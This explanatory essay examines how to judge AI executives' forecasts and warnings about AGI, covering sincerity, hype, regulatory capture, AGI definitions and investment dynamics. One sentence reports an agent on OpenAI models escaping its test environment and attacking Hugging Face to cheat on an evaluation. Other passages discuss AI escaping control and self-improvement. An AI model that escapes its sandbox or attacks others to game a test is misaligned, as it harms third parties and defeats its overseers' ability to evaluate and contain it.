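# How to read AI companies' statements about the future: belief, hype and evidence

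## What AI companies say about the future, and four ways to take it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their leaders say that machines able to match or outdo people at most mental work are close, and that such machines could do enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Few industries say such things about their own products. AI that matches people across most mental work is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others define it differently, and TIME noted in January 2025 that no definition is universally accepted.

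### Who speaks, and about what

Chief executives make most of these statements, in essays, podcasts and testimony. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both write at length about the future; an essay Amodei published in January 2026 ran to 19,000 words, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. Researchers post more loosely on social media, and sometimes only hint at what they mean. In January 2025 some fans read teasers by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had secretly built AGI. Altman told them to cut their expectations "100x", and Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, complained of "vague AI hype", according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

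Official posts commit the whole company. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, for instance, forecasts that within a few years AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Legal filings have the fewest readers. A company that offers shares to the public must list what could go wrong under the heading "risk factors", and investors can sue over what it misstates or leaves out.

The statements are mostly of four kinds. Some give dates for AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Amodei thought it "could come as early as 2026". In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) played his podcast guests a clip in which Elon Musk, the founder of the developer xAI, expected AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, or the next at the latest. Others warn of catastrophe. In September 2026 an Anthropic whistleblower said that AI could "kill us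 all" by 2030, and *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) presents the remark alongside the replies it drew.

Announcements of results are a third kind. They are usually about a new model or a test score, but they can also be about an accident. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that some observers called even this a marketing stunt.

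The two best-known chief executives also make forecasts about jobs, but they differ in tone. The newsletter essay *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* compares Amodei's prediction of 20 percent unemployment with Altman's milder view that whole classes of jobs will disappear but the world will grow richer and people will find new things to do.

### From 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) already wrote in its first post that human-level AI could bring benefits that were hard to fathom and damage that was equally hard to imagine, and that it was hard to predict when it would come. Its 2018 Charter still called the timeline uncertain. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gained 100 million users in two months and gave these ideas a mass audience. Three months after the release, OpenAI promised in *Planning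 for AGI and beyond* to "operate as if these risks are existential". In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing and testing of models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Two weeks later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

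After that the predicted dates moved closer. In January 2025 Altman was "confident" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" was perhaps two years away. By July Altman said that we are in the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes our own. In September he and Amodei were among the industry leaders who called for a general slowdown. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, the US president and Chinese authorities dismissed the fears. The exchange reopened an old argument, traced in ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), over whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether its makers are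 doing enough to prevent that.

Some of what once sounded like salesmanship has happened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now did most of the programming at the leading AI firms, and he reported similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Altman's forecast of novel insights is a clearer example, because people judged it at the time. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called Altman's essay a classic of "hyping up the promise of AGI", and Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas* reported that experts doubted whether true scientific insight was within reach. The forecast was right, because during 2026 AI systems solved mathematics problems that had long been open, which takes new ideas.

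### The four readings

One way to take the statements is at face value, as coming from people who say that AGI is near and dangerous because they think so. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends this reading of the warnings. He points out that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, in many cases before they worked in the industry, and that experts with no company ties are as worried as those inside. The founding post of 2015 fits his account, since OpenAI then had nothing to sell, though it did have researchers to recruit. Belief would also explain why OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing capacity while its revenue is relatively small, which Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, attributes to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". This reading is harder to reconcile with a fact in the headline of Umoh, *AI leaders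 are warning the race is dangerous*, which is that the same leaders are trying to win that race. OpenAI had already addressed this in its Charter, where it argued that it could not influence how AGI affects society by advocacy alone and had to be at the cutting edge. A sincere person could reason that way, but so could someone who wanted to build AGI anyway.

Many listeners hear a sales pitch instead. Barfield observed that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that Altman's pronouncements often resemble "hustles" or "pitches". Warnings can raise the same suspicion, because saying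 that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. The columnist Brian Merchant made that argument in March 2023, in a column that the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled two months later. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the argument again.

The third reading looks to governments rather than customers. If AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, the state may decide to license a few builders, and the firms that asked for licences are well placed to get them. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, the Los Angeles Times compared it with the conduct of social media companies such as Facebook, which asked for regulation and then got a seat at the table when legislators wrote the laws. The usual name for the result is regulatory capture: rules shaped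 so that they serve the established firms they are meant to restrain. Alexander, who thinks the theory false, calls it the most popular of the cynical ones. (He lists another, that talk of extinction draws newspaper space away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.)

Self-persuasion is harder to detect, because nobody involved is lying. A person whose salary, shares, reputation and friendships all depend on a belief will find it easy to hold, and may search less hard for reasons to drop it. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge University, gave Barfield a kinder explanation, which is that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies pursuing them. In that case the belief comes before the money instead of being partly a result of it. Either way, the employees sincerely agree with one another,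 but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The four readings are often compatible, though commentators tend to pick one and argue against the rest. Suppose the head of an imaginary AI developer tells a conference, "Within three years our systems will do most scientific research, and unless the government licenses companies like ours, one of these systems will cause a disaster." She has worried about this since graduate school. Her audience includes drug companies deciding whose models to buy, and she is raising money next month. Licensing would require her firm to set up a compliance department, but it would keep start-ups out of the market. After a decade among colleagues who, like her, have a financial stake in AI's success, she thinks three years is a cautious estimate. All four readings are true of her, so proving that the speech helped sales would not show that she was insincere.

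### Sincerity, accuracy and self-interest

Whether she believes what she said in her speech, whether it is accurate, and whether it serves her are separate questions. Accurate here means that it fits the facts or, for a forecast, what later happens. Commentators often argue that because a claim is profitable, she cannot believe it, and that it is therefore false, but each of those inferences needs its own evidence.

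Altman's forecast of novel insights, for example, served OpenAI's interests and was also accurate. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of its model GPT-2, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it was unsure how they would affect society. Altman now calls that worry "misplaced". If the company felt the worry at the time, it was sincere but mistaken. Some speakers also have an interest in dismissing alarm. Jensen Huang, who called the fears of September 2026 "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells developers their chips and would lose business in a slowdown. Neither man's interests prove him wrong, but they do reduce the weight of his statements as testimony. If a speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, a listener learns very little from hearing it and has to look for other evidence.

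The word "hype" blurs these questions more than any other. In its plainest sense, hype means public claims that raise expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. A claim can be hype even if the speaker sincerely believes it or it later comes true, because the test is the evidence available at the time. Zeff could have been right to call Altman's essay hype in 2025 even though its best-known prediction came true in 2026.

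Scholars who study hype usually want motive in the definition as well. Bareis, in *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, describes a social dynamic built on emotionally staging an "opportunistically exaggerated" future. He argues that the people who drive it are bullshitting rather than lying, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense that they do not care whether what they say is true. This may well describe some speakers, but applying it to a particular one requires knowing their state of mind, and applying the plainer definition does not. Bareis is more useful on the audience's role. "You cannot hype alone", he told Hendrix, and a journalist who repeats a big claim from Altman to win clicks contributes to the hype.

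Critics can also contribute to hype. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics of this kind keep the promoters' picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as though they were to "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). Vinsel had journalists and academics in mind, and Vice later applied the idea to talk of AI doom. With AI, the promoters often describe the dangers themselves, which Vinsel, writing about outside critics, did not quite foresee. The term fits only where the underlying claim about the technology is inflated, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the claim is inflated.

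### Two ways to be wrong

Investors who believe a promise that turns out to be false can lose money, and governments that believe it can plan for growth that does not arrive. An official who spends the year on superintelligence also has less time for harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination. Kersting, who expects machines to take a very long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do, is far more concerned about those harms.

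The opposite mistake is to dismiss a warning that turns out to be true, which loses time people could have used to prepare. People can easily make this mistake for reasons unrelated to evidence. O hEigeartaigh said that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. Such talk also comes from people with something to sell.

Investors and governments have recovered from bad bets on technology before, but a society that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second chance. But the stakes alone can't decide what to believe, or whoever described the largest catastrophe would always win the argument. Likelihood matters too, though even a fairly low one can justify a modest response. O hEigeartaigh allowed that AGI may come much later than Altman and Amodei predict, but he would still plan for it, as he would for a chance of another giant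 pandemic by 2030.

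## Pinning down what a statement claims

Nobody can estimate how likely a claim is without knowing what would make it false, and many statements about advanced AI don't specify this. One person may hear "AGI is close" as a forecast of better chatbots next spring, and another as a forecast of an economy without human workers, so they can argue about it without actually disagreeing. People who run forecasting contests have to prevent this ambiguity to decide who won. They can use what decision analysts call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future, but couldn't ask what the speaker meant, could answer it yes or no.

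### Five blanks to fill

A forecast that passes the test specifies a capability, a date, a probability, any conditions it depends on, and a way to measure the result. The imaginary executive who told a conference "Within three years our systems will do most scientific research" gave a date but only partly specified the capability. "Most scientific research" could mean most of the hours, the papers or the money. Doing it could mean running analyses that people have chosen, or choosing the questions too. Taken literally, "will" means a probability of 100 percent, which she surely did not intend.

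A checkable version might be: "If no government restricts the use of AI systems, there is an 80 percent chance that, three years from today, they will have chosen the question, analysed the data and drafted the text for over half the papers in the ten most cited journals, as declared by the papers' human authors." This is clumsy, and the listener had to make up most of it, which shows how little the speaker committed herself to. A journalist can ask her whether she accepts the rewritten version. Anyone else can write down the weakest and strongest readings her words allow. The weakest is that scientists will use AI somewhere in most projects, which would surprise nobody, and the strongest is that most scientists will be out of work.

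Her other claim was that one of these systems will cause a disaster unless the government licenses companies like hers. If no disaster happens, she can credit the licences if the government issued them, or say the disaster is still coming if it didn't. A listener can't tell exactly what she is claiming unless she says how large a disaster she means and over what period. She also needs to give its probability with and without licensing, because only the difference between the two supports her case for licences.

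Probability is the part of a forecast that speakers most often express in words instead of numbers. Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, once asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. "May" and "could" are even vaguer, since they fit any chance above zero. "As early as" gives the earliest date but not the latest. Speakers also tend to omit conditions, such as whether investors keep paying for larger computers, and they rarely propose a way to measure the outcome.

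### "We know how to build AGI"

In *Reflections*, a post for ChatGPT's second birthday, Altman wrote on 5 January 2025 that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not define AGI or give a date, condition or measure. He was confident about knowing how to build AGI, but he put no probability on its arrival. "Know how" could mean that OpenAI had a complete method and needed only money and chips, or that it had a line of research he expected to work. Because he set no deadline, it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

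Sometimes a speaker supplies a missing detail elsewhere. VentureBeat (2025) noted that Altman's post had no timeline, but in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published at about the same time, he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Taken together, the two statements give AGI a better than even chance of arriving within four years, though it is still unclear exactly what would count as AGI.

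The post also forecasts that during 2025 AI agents "may" begin to "join the workforce" and have a material effect on what companies produce. An economist could come close to measuring that effect, but "may" means that no outcome could have refuted the forecast. Dropping that word, as people do when they retell a forecast, turns a possibility into a prediction. Retelling can also attach a quotation to the wrong source. Nolan credited the January post with a line about superintelligence "in a few thousand days", but Altman had written it the previous September in the essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he added that it might take longer.

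Two weeks after *Reflections*, Altman told his followers that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He promised "some very cool stuff" but asked them to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). The two statements are consistent, because a company can know how to build something it has not built. But they leave very different impressions, and in neither did Altman say how far off AGI was. "100x" doesn't clarify this if nobody has put a number on the original expectations.

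Much of the excitement Altman was trying to calm came from hints that OpenAI's staff had been posting. Early that month, he had posted a six-word story himself: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it was about either the idea that we live in a simulation or the difficulty of knowing when AI's takeoff happens, and that he liked how it worked in other ways too. Fortune (2025) suggested that his objection to hype applied to his own post. Fortune also quoted a news report that OpenAI staff had told friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The report's sources were in the US government and at leading AI companies, so readers were learning about the staff's mood at second or third hand.

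Readers then guessed at what the hints left out. Gwern Branwen, an outside writer on AI, suggested that the staff were euphoric because they had watched their models improve so fast, and that OpenAI might have reached the point where AI improves itself. According to Nolan, Branwen's post fuelled the rumour that OpenAI already had AGI. The staff had not claimed this, so they could not be proved wrong if the rumour was false.

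A hint is some evidence of its author's mood, and this mood had a real cause because OpenAI had just announced o3, a much stronger model. But staff were also promoting the new models, and readers can't tell from a hint which motive prompted it. When OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained about vague hype that month, he also made specific claims, saying that many research problems were unsolved and that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.

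### What counts as AGI

Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" implies an established definition of AGI, but OpenAI has used more than one. In articles about the same post, TIME used the definition from OpenAI's Charter, which is about economically valuable work, while VentureBeat used another of the company's phrases, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a firmer definition, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

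*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes ranking general AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were at the lowest level, "emerging AGI", which requires only the ability of an unskilled person. A 2025 safety paper from the same company focuses on a much higher level, equal to the top one percent of skilled adults.

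Suppose a chief executive says "AGI by the end of 2028". The definition decides what she has promised:

| Definition | What would have to be true by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AI outperforms people at most paid work, which on a literal reading includes nursing and construction |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | People agree that AI is smarter in general, whether or not any job has changed |
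| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 | OpenAI's systems can earn about $100 billion in profits |
| Google DeepMind, "emerging" | Nothing new, as this happened by 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, "competent" | AI matches at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Google DeepMind, top one percent | AI matches 99 percent of skilled adults across the same range |

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that writes software and advertising well but is mediocre at everything else. A system that outdid every scientist might earn little if three competitors sold equally good ones. The Charter's version could arrive years after the others if robots lag behind software. Someone who says that AGI is here and someone who says that it is twenty years away may therefore expect much the same future. A speaker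 can also use a demanding definition when describing the benefits and an easy one when announcing success, so it is worth checking whether the definition changes within a speech.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei dislikes the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote about "powerful AI" instead and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay also lists the properties he means, so the phrase is more than rhetoric.

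The genius is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has no body, but it can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, operate laboratory equipment through one, and spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. The country consists of copies of this model, and the machines that trained it can run millions of them. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in a team.

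A listener can check these parts one at a time. The number of copies and their speed follow from the supply of chips. Testers can measure stamina by setting longer and longer tasks. The Nobel comparison is much harder to check, because laureates earn the prize for particular discoveries and no exam measures what they have in common. Open problems are a fair test of mathematical ability, and AI systems have now solved some, but that doesn't show the same systems can design a good biology experiment or write a good novel. To check a claim about "most relevant fields", someone also has to decide which fields are relevant.

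Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that it could also take much longer. Separately, he expected it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and he discussed what would hold it back, including slow experiments and the rules for clinical trials. A critic who thinks that trials will take just as long as before has a reason to doubt the forecast about biology, but not the one about when powerful AI will arrive.

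### Words with two meanings

Some words seem to specify a capability when they don't. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine terms that have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings, which is common. They call it strategic when speakers gain from the broad meaning and can retreat to the narrow one if anybody objects. Their name for this practice is "glosslighting", from glossary and gaslighting. They use a philosophical method, comparing what engineers mean by terms such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" with what the public is likely to understand.

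Their clearest example is the word "reasoning". A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models solve more problems when they first write out intermediate steps. Wei's team put "reasoning" in quotation marks in the text and left open whether the model was actually doing it, but their title said without such marks that the method "Elicits Reasoning". Altman's use of "agents" fits the pattern too. Engineers use the word for a model running in a loop with tools and memory, but the public understands an agent as a person who acts for others, which is the only sense in which an agent joins a workforce.

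LaCroix and colleagues show that the double meanings exist. They picked their examples to illustrate the argument, so the examples don't show how common the practice is. They also argue that the practice drives hype and investment, but they measure neither. They suggest calling reasoning "multi-step pattern completion", which sounds feeble, but a description of how a system works does not settle what it can do. For checking a claim, a more useful replacement is a description of the task that states which problems the system was given, how many it solved, and how much help it had.

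In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined whole texts. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 powerful executives and investors, found 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters on technology and society, and selected 14, two by each of seven authors, including Altman, Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen. Musk and Hassabis are missing because tweets and most speeches were too short or too loose for the method.

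The next step was to label individual sentences as expressing the doctrine or resisting it. Each label counts once or twice depending on its importance, and the totals are per thousand words. A text's "adherence" is its supporting total minus its resisting total, and its "balance" is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. A text with 10 points per thousand words for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

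On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but they varied widely. Andreessen's two were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's prepared remarks for the 2023 AI Safety Summit leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. In the other, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, but Pérez-Urbina warns that, with only two texts each, the difference may come from the audience.

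The finding about risk depends partly on the scoring. Proposing a technical remedy counts double in the doctrine's favour, so an engineer who described a danger and then a sound way to prevent it would add to the pattern. Pérez-Urbina calls this sequence a "tactic" and a "strategic preamble", which implies a plan. But an author who believed that safety research was the best protection would write in the same order. Pérez-Urbina also cautions that the scores are not objective measures of anyone's beliefs.

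LaCroix and colleagues say explicitly that their argument does not depend on the speaker's intent. By "strategic" they mean that the effects are foreseeable and that institutions reward them, even if the speaker sincerely holds one of the meanings. This is a narrow technical sense, and in everyday use the word implies planning, so their own title has the double meaning they warn about. Close reading can establish what a text allows an audience to believe, but finding out what the speaker intended requires other evidence, such as private messages or conduct.

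### A dispute over a paraphrase

In November 2026 a reporter and a chief executive disagreed about what he had claimed. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The story's headline, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", was stronger. In the text, critics raise free will because they fear a slippery slope.

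Mills linked the view to Amodei by citing his public statements. In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases where people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said he had often argued for human control.

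Amodei wrote in reply the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought the report had blurred the two. An Axios spokesperson told Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that the outlet stood by its story, which "speaks for itself", and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

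Both sides could be right, because they were addressing different claims. Amodei denied the phrase in the headline, which Mills had not quoted him as saying. Axios stood by a report whose text made a weaker claim, about some decisions and some employees. His denial does little to rebut that claim, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction easily. For example, a car that brakes by itself makes a life-critical decision without governing anyone. It is harder to describe an AI that decides who gets what in an economy as completing a task, although he had offered that only as one possibility.

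The report also combined a forecast with a recommendation. Mills wrote that some employees believed humanity "will — and in many cases should" hand over authority. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good". Someone who expects a handover and dreads it agrees with the forecast but not the recommendation.

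Amodei's rivals were no more precise. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about government by AI. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses unnamed executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. None of them had said which decisions they would give to an AI, what proof of its competence they would ask for first, or who could take the decisions back, and a reader would need to know this to compare their positions.

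## What companies gain from promises and from warnings

A company can profit from a forecast years before anyone knows whether it was right. Sociologists have described this in fields from gene therapy to fuel cells. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente (2006) drew the findings together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, which defines expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". Expectations change what people do now by persuading investors to pay, helping researchers choose what to work on, and giving officials a reason to support that work.

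### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente described the usual sequence. Someone announces that a technology could do something valuable. The promise is broad enough to appeal to people with different aims, and some of them offer money, equipment or political support. This gives the promoters a few years in which nobody expects finished results. Meanwhile, other people start to plan around the promise. A rival firm starts its own programme in case the promise is true, and a government sets up a fund because other governments have. By then the promise has become a requirement. Rivals have to show that they are keeping up, and the original promoters have to deliver, or at least report enough progress to keep their backers.

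Forecasts sometimes come true partly because companies act on them. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year (he later changed this to every two years). Chipmakers planned their products to match because each assumed its competitors would, which is partly why the forecast held for decades. In the late 1990s Daimler promised to have fuel-cell cars on sale by 2004, and other carmakers started programmes so as not to fall behind, but hardly anyone drives a fuel-cell car today.

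The money that a promise attracts is poor evidence that it will come true. It shows that some people believe the promise and that others are afraid to bet against it. With AI, though, money also buys chips and researchers, so funding a promise makes it somewhat more likely to come true.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) traces investment in AGI up to April 2025. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, partly to pursue AGI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from investors led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion, in the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up. AGI also attracted political allies, including President Trump, who endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure.

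The requirement has since spread to firms that were rich long before ChatGPT. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026 alone, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. A board that privately doubts AGI still has to consider what happens if a competitor builds it first. Once a company has signed a 30-year lease, its executives have a strong reason to keep saying that the demand will come.

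Start-ups have another reason to promise a lot. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, as saying in 2023 that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype". Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail, so they look for companies that could repay the whole fund many times over. A founder who offers them a modest, reliable profit probably won't get funding. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, investors openly encourage founders to overpromise.

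### Deep hype

Ordinary hype doesn't last long, because the product arrives and people can try it. Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". He lists nine uncertainties that sustain such promises. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will earn money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

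Each uncertainty leaves room for another promise. If AGI has no expected date, for example, a promoter can say it is close enough to need money now without having to deliver it by any particular time. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites work by van Lente and colleagues to argue that technologies with vague uses recover from disappointment more easily than those with a single purpose. If a new form of insulin doesn't control blood sugar, its makers can't say that it was really for something else.

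His paper is theoretical, and he chose the statements it discusses. He explains how vagueness could help promoters but doesn't show that they are vague on purpose. For instance, he writes that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. He also treats AGI as "not technically feasible", although he reports elsewhere that researchers disagree about this. In 2025 he could call AGI almost entirely speculative. Since then AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and taken over most of the programming at the leading firms, so part of what the companies promised can now be checked.

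The idea of deep hype is more useful as a test of single statements. Altman wrote in February 2025 that "the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically". Economists can measure prices, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that by the end of 2028 it was "more likely than not" that a person could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and the system would do so entirely on its own. Clark's forecast has a date, a rough probability and a specific capability, so it isn't deep hype, even though it may be useful to a company that is raising money.

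Clark's forecast was also a warning, since Anthropic regards self-improving AI as a serious danger. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses it alongside the historic sums that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising at the time. Belsunces Gonçalves likewise thinks that warnings serve much the same purpose as promises. He calls fears of extinction "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones.

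### Danger as advertising

Critics say that warnings benefit AI companies by making their products look powerful, drawing attention from present harms to a distant catastrophe, and creating fear that leads to rules that keep out competitors. A warning could have any one of these effects without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

All three became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anticipating skepticism, Coxon had written that "this is not a marketing stunt".

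Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is of the greatest importance and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, wrote that stories of rogue agents bring press coverage and impress potential investors. Serazio, a professor of communication, argued from share prices that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. A customer may conclude that such a technology can certainly handle ordinary tasks like answering email. Altman, who heads an AI company himself, has also complained of "fear-based marketing".

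The charge does not require anyone to lie. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio calls their alarm part of the sale "intentional or not". On this view, sincerity makes the advertising more effective, because an audience is more likely to believe a frightened researcher than a publicist.

Several writers reply that such warnings would make terrible advertising. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith makes a similar complaint about the AI companies' pitch. Alexander says that if the warnings were a corporate plot, they would be an "incredibly dumb" one.

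The comparison with Ford is weaker than it looks, because a truck that catches fire is defective, while an AI that could outwit its makers would have to be very capable. But the companies are also warning that nobody can be sure such a system will obey. That could put off a firm that wants software to handle its accounts, since it needs the software to be both capable and obedient. Investors may care less, because they share in the profits if things go well, and losing their money wouldn't matter to them if everyone died. So the same warning could help a company raise capital but make it harder to win customers.

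Warnings also hurt AI companies politically. Serazio notes that AI is already deeply unpopular, and Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research. Companies rarely advertise in ways that help legislators ban their products. But the damage from a warning falls on the whole industry, while some of the benefit may go only to the company that gives it. A developer that says AI is dangerous and presents itself as careful is also criticising its rivals. Seymour finds this argument in the companies' own defence that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

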